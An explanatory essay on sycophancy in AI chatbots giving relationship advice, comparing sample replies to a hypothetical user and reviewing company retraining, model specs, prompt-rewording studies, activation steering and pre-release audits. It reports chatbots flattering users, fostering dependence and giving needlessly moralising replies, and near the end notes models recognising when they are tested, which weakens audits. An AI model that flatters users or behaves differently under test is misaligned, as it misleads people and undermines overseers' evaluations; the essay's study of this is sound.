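> I'm so sorry, what a horrible week. You'd paid the deposit and done the organising, and he left you to sort it out seven days before your dad's birthday. Anyone would have snapped. He needed to hear it, and his silence since then shows what he's like. You don't owe him an apology, and he should be the one to get in touch.

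The second asks about Tom's.

> I'm so sorry, what a horrible week. You'd paid the deposit and done the organising, and a week is little time to fix it. Of course you're angry. I've only heard your side, so I can't say who was right. Did he say why he pulled out, or has anything changed for him this year? How might "you've always been selfish" have sounded with your parents listening? It could be worth asking him before you decide who owes whom an apology.

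Ruth would get the same sympathy from either reply. The affirming reply adds a judgment that her account can't support and a guess about Tom's character. The questioning reply might remind her that Tom lost some of his work in the spring, which she knew but left out.

The questioning reply openly declines to give a verdict because, as Cheng and colleagues found, people often take a neutral reply as approval.

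*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) distinguishes engaging with what a user says from deferring to it. One of its tests is whether advice challenges the user's own framing, and criticizing other people in the story doesn't count. The questioning reply challenges Ruth's framing, but the affirming reply only criticizes Tom.

However, the questioning reply leaves Ruth without an answer late in the evening, when she wanted one. And if Tom had frightened her for years, asking how her words sounded to him would suggest that she was responsible for his feelings. A chatbot that always asked for the other side would therefore respond badly to some of the people who most need support.

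A chatbot that always objects is no better than one that always affirms. In a conversation from Cheng and colleagues' live-chat experiment, reproduced by The Decoder, the disapproving chatbot said a user's decision not to invite a sibling was unjustified, though it had no more information about the sibling's side than the affirming version did.

### Retraining on the conversations that go wrong

Anthropic had found that Claude was more often sycophantic when users pushed back, and that users pushed back most in conversations about relationships. It identified the kinds of pushback that led to sycophantic replies, such as criticizing Claude's first assessment or adding a lot of one-sided detail, and made up relationship problems that included them. In such a scenario, a user like Ruth might object that the chatbot obviously doesn't know her brother, then list four other times he let her down.

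Claude wrote two replies to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well each followed Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave. This replaces a human rater's taste with written principles. But written criteria can reward agreement too, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues found when they trained models for supportiveness.

*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) had already reported that training on invented examples made Google's PaLM models less likely to repeat a user's opinion. The training worked best after the researchers removed examples with claims the model couldn't correctly label as true or false. Family quarrels rarely have a known answer, so Anthropic's grader had to use principles instead.

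Anthropic tested the new models on real conversations that users had shared through its feedback button and in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic. It gave each new model the first part of a conversation as though the model had written the earlier replies itself. Models tend to stay consistent with earlier replies that appear to be their own, so this is a deliberately hard test.

In relationship conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. The rate also fell in other areas of personal guidance, although the new scenarios were all about relationships. In one conversation, a user asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy. An older model, Sonnet 4.6, changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 said the texts themselves weren't clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

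Anthropic says it can't tell how much the new training data contributed, because many other things changed between the two models. The company did not compare Opus 4.7 with an otherwise identical model trained without the scenarios. The halving was measured only on this test, so it doesn't mean that the 25% rate in ordinary relationship conversations fell to 12 or 13%. The test may slightly favour newer models, since Anthropic chose conversations in which older ones had failed. Claude models did the grading in both training and testing, so flattery that they tend to miss could have survived both.

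A less sycophantic model can be unpleasant in other ways. In its assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that sycophancy had "markedly improved" since Sonnet 4.6, but that "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising, had become slightly more common. If Ruth got a lecture on forgiveness, she might stop reading.

### What OpenAI and Google report

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to under 6% in tests designed to draw them out. That October it added a test, described in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, for replies that encourage unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT.

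OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on an emotional-reliance test for users under 18. OpenAI trained Astra not to present itself to these users as a substitute for real relationships. OpenAI also says the model should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships" with users of any age. The test uses cases chosen to be difficult, so its scores don't measure how often the model's replies encourage emotional reliance in normal use.

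OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists seven points about Astra as the most important, and sycophancy is not among them. A test of dependence can't replace a test of sycophancy, because a chatbot could encourage Ruth to see her friends more and still tell her that Tom was entirely to blame.

Google has also claimed "reduced sycophancy" for Gemini 3. Its announcement, quoted in *Google Gemini sycophancy performance across models* (2026), lists this among several safety improvements without giving a figure. Readers can't tell from this how large the reduction was or whether it covered personal advice.

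### What the companies say they want

In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic writes that Claude should not flatter people or try to make them use it more than is good for them. Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, by adding something to their lives. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while helping them find support elsewhere. Anthropic also writes that if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, something has probably gone wrong.

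In its equivalent, the Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to be sycophantic and says that the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrased the question. In October 2025 it added a section on respecting users' ties to other people, which covers users who treat the chatbot as a companion.

The two companies want much the same thing on flattery and dependence, and the questioning reply to Ruth would fit either document better. But writing down an aim doesn't guarantee that a chatbot will follow it. OpenAI's Model Spec already included an instruction against sycophancy when the company released the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025. The documents are more useful to outsiders, who can compare a chatbot's replies with what its maker promised.

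### The protest over GPT-4o

Users don't always welcome a less agreeable chatbot. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many people complained that the new model was curt and cold, and some who had confided in the old one said they had lost a friend. Sam Altman said that some users wanted the old manner back because nobody else had ever been supportive of them. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for subscribers. About a week after the launch, it also made GPT-5 friendlier, with small touches such as "Good question", and said its tests showed no increase in sycophancy.

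The protest doesn't show that people will reject a chatbot that disagrees with them. OpenAI had changed the model's abilities, tone and usage limits at once, and had removed the old model without warning. Much of the anger was about the new model's coldness and the loss of the old one. A company can reduce that anger by keeping the warm tone and giving people notice. The most attached users may also have been a small minority. When OpenAI finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. But only subscribers could choose it, and 0.1% of ChatGPT's users could be hundreds of thousands of people.

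ChatGPT already lets users adjust its tone and warmth. A similar setting for agreement would leave many users with the kind of reply that causes concern, because when Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose among three chatbots, more than half chose the affirming one. A setting for warmth is easier to defend, provided the company checks that a warmer style doesn't also make the chatbot more likely to agree with users, as it did when researchers trained models to be warm.

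### Turning statements into questions

Users can reword a message without waiting months for a company to retrain its chatbot. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) tested how much wording affects sycophancy. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, wrote 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable subjects, such as whether couples who share a mother tongue have stronger bonds. A language model turned each question into ten other versions, including plain statements, beliefs ("I believe…") and convictions ("I am convinced…"). GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered them all, and two models graded the answers for sycophancy on a scale from 0 to 15.

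Questions drew almost no sycophancy. The other versions scored 24 percentage points higher, or about 3.6 points on the scale. Answers were more sycophantic the more certain the user sounded. Part of this gap is expected, because a bare question contains no opinion for the chatbot to agree with. The increase from statements to convictions is more informative, since the user took a position in both.

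The researchers then tried several ways to reduce sycophancy when a user had not asked a question. The figures below come from their statistical model and have no everyday unit. Lower figures mean less sycophancy.

| What the researchers did | Estimated sycophancy |
|---|---|
| Nothing to reduce sycophancy | 1.13 |
| Told the model not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
| Told the model to turn the message into a question, then answer it | 0.16 |
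| Had a second model write the question and pass it on | −0.55 |

Turning the message into a question worked better than asking the chatbot to be less sycophantic. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" helped only a little, less than asking did.

A company could build the rewording into its product using little extra computing power, but it would help Ruth less than these results suggest. If she typed "I was right to tell Tom he's selfish", software could turn it into "Was I right to tell Tom he's selfish?", but the question would still come with her one-sided account of the deposit, the short notice and the two days of silence. If the software removed that account as well, the chatbot would have little to respond to, and she would probably feel less understood. Dubois and colleagues tested short messages on general subjects and did not measure how the answers affected anyone.

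Direct instructions can also fail or go too far. *SWAY* (2026) reports that telling models not to be sycophantic left some unchanged and made others worse. Telling them to reason through counterfactuals, such as how the answer would change if the user had leaned the other way, worked much better and brought most models close to zero on the study's scale. But Claude Haiku, which already tended to lean against users, leaned further against them, and its score went from −0.081 to −0.374. A company would therefore have to retest each instruction whenever it changed the model.

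### What the model assumes about the user

A chatbot may side with Ruth because it treats her message as a request for comfort. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked models to describe what a user probably wanted. For messages about personal conflicts and advice, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase, appearing in 12 to 16% of the models' answers.

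Stating such assumptions could make a model's replies more sycophantic instead of leading it to correct the assumptions. Once a model has written that Ruth wants reassurance, it would naturally go on to reassure her.

The researchers had more success when they changed the model's internal calculations. They first trained a probe, a simple formula that estimates from those calculations how strongly the model makes a given assumption. The probe also gives them a direction in which to push the model:

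h′ = h + αv

Here h is the list of numbers inside the model at one point in its calculations, v is the direction linked to the assumption, and α sets how far to push h in that direction. A negative α weakens the assumption. When the researchers weakened the assumption that users wanted emotional support, two Llama models validated users less. Strengthening the assumption that users wanted information made the models slightly more likely to challenge a user's framing.

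This reduced the quality of the answers only slightly. Scores from a separate preference model fell by at most about 10% over the range the researchers used, but by more than half when they pushed directly against sycophancy. Surprisingly, pushing a model to assume that the user wanted objectivity made its answers vaguer, possibly because it avoided taking a position. The method also did little about factual mistakes. A company would not want to make the same adjustment for everyone, since some users need comfort.

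The link between stated assumptions and sycophancy may vary between models. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between the assumption that a user wanted emotional support and how much the reply validated them. In a separate test with 300 requests for advice, *Social Priors* (2026) found a correlation of 0.31 in an unmodified model and none in one of four modified versions.

Cheng, Sieh and colleagues think models make these assumptions because they learned from conversations between people, whereas users expect more objectivity from an AI. One group was asked what the posters of 50 Reddit posts about disputes wanted, and 68% of the answers were reassurance or empathy. Another group was asked to imagine putting the same question to an AI and say what they would expect from it, and 54% of the answers were reassurance or empathy. The two percentages aren't directly comparable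 because the groups answered different questions. But the second is still more than half, so a model that assumes Ruth wants some comfort isn't far wrong.

The researchers also suggest showing users these assumptions and letting them make corrections. If Ruth saw that the chatbot had rated her as mainly seeking reassurance, she could tell it that she wanted to know whether she had been unfair. Nobody yet knows how people would use such a display.

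### Leaving the decision with the user

In August 2025, OpenAI said that ChatGPT should help people think through questions like "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" rather than answer them. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues tested ways of getting models to do this. They measured how often a model's answers gave the user a ready-made interpretation, decision or text.

Their simplest method added a line about the user's goal to each message. Models gave fewer ready-made answers when the line said the user wanted to work the matter out alone, and more when it said the user wanted a fast answer. When models had to choose the goal themselves, three commercial models chose a fast answer 49 to 58% of the time, while small, freely available models did so at most 8% of the time. Just telling models to think about users' long-term goals wasn't enough.

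The researchers also retrained four of the small models on about 6,800 pairs of replies in which the preferred one left more of the thinking to the user. This worked about as well as adding the line.

Both methods lowered the replies' apparent quality. The models that gave the fewest ready-made answers received the lowest scores from a preference model, and the retrained ones asked more clarifying questions, which tend to lower such scores. The 200 people who compared replies preferred the ready-made ones, but chose the retrained models' replies when asked which would better help them develop their own interpretation. Training on the first kind of judgement will therefore produce a different chatbot from training on the second. The study did not test whether anyone made better decisions with the retrained models.

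There is also a case for telling Ruth whether she was right, because she asked, and a chatbot that never gives an opinion may seem evasive or patronising. Her account is better evidence about her own behaviour than about Tom's, because she was there and has no reason to make herself look worse. A chatbot could reasonably tell her that calling him selfish in front of their parents was harsh, even if he had no good excuse, while leaving open why he pulled out.

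Constant criticism from a chatbot doesn't make people think for themselves either. Over the three-week experiment, people increasingly asked the chatbot that challenged them for verdicts on right and wrong.

Prompts to take a break, which OpenAI lists among its protections for teenagers, can shorten a conversation but don't change the replies.

### Social friction

Anat Perry has argued that empathy is valuable partly because it takes effort. Her commentary *In defense of social friction* (2026), published in *Science* alongside Cheng and colleagues' experiments, makes a related case for friction such as criticism, pushback and misunderstandings. She thinks people need it to grow morally and take responsibility. "It doesn't make us feel good, this friction, but we learn from it," she told Scientific American for its article *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*.

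If Perry is right, even the questioning reply is a poor substitute for a difficult phone call. Ruth can close the chatbot whenever she dislikes a question, without risking a relationship. But if Tom tells her that she humiliated him, she has to answer him or lose him. So the most useful part of the questioning reply may be the suggestion that she ask him.

But friction doesn't always teach people something worth learning. Some of the LGBTQ+ people whom Hobbs and colleagues surveyed turned to chatbots because those around them disapproved of who they were. More criticism would have done them no good. Perry's argument works best for people like Ruth, who have mostly reasonable relatives they could ring.

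Perry writes that solutions to the problem are "unlikely to arise organically from current market incentives", as quoted by Neuroscience News.

### Testing for sycophancy before release

Cheng and colleagues want regulators to require behavioural audits that measure how sycophantic a model is before the public can use it. Georgetown Law (2025) proposes that companies accept audits and independent evaluation, and publish information about sycophancy. An audit might have caught the sycophancy in the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI released without testing for it.

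Outsiders can already do some of this work. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) audited three generations of Google's Gemini models, using 8,830 responses to seven kinds of prompt designed to cause trouble. He rated sycophancy and truthfulness separately on five-point scales, because a pass or fail would not distinguish a little flattery from a lot. But outside researchers can usually test a model only after its release.

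An audit that used only the Reddit posts from Cheng and colleagues would give a perfect score to a chatbot that condemned everyone, so auditors would also need disputes in which the user was in the right. They could also run the test suggested earlier for Ruth, describing each quarrel twice, once from each side, so that they wouldn't have to decide who was to blame.

Auditors would have to test exchanges of several messages, because a single message gives the user no chance to push back. They would also have to vary the wording. Dana Calacci of Pennsylvania State University told Scientific American that sycophancy tends to get worse in longer interactions, and that small changes in how a question is asked can affect the answer. Other researchers have reversed models' verdicts on Reddit disputes by changing details such as pronouns and tone.

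A company could also train its model to do well on a published audit without improving it elsewhere, so auditors should keep some cases secret. Secret cases may not be enough if a model can recognise a test. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 remarked significantly more often than earlier models that it might be in a test. Auditors could reduce this problem by using real conversations that people had agreed to share, as Anthropic did in its stress test, and by repeating the measurements after release.
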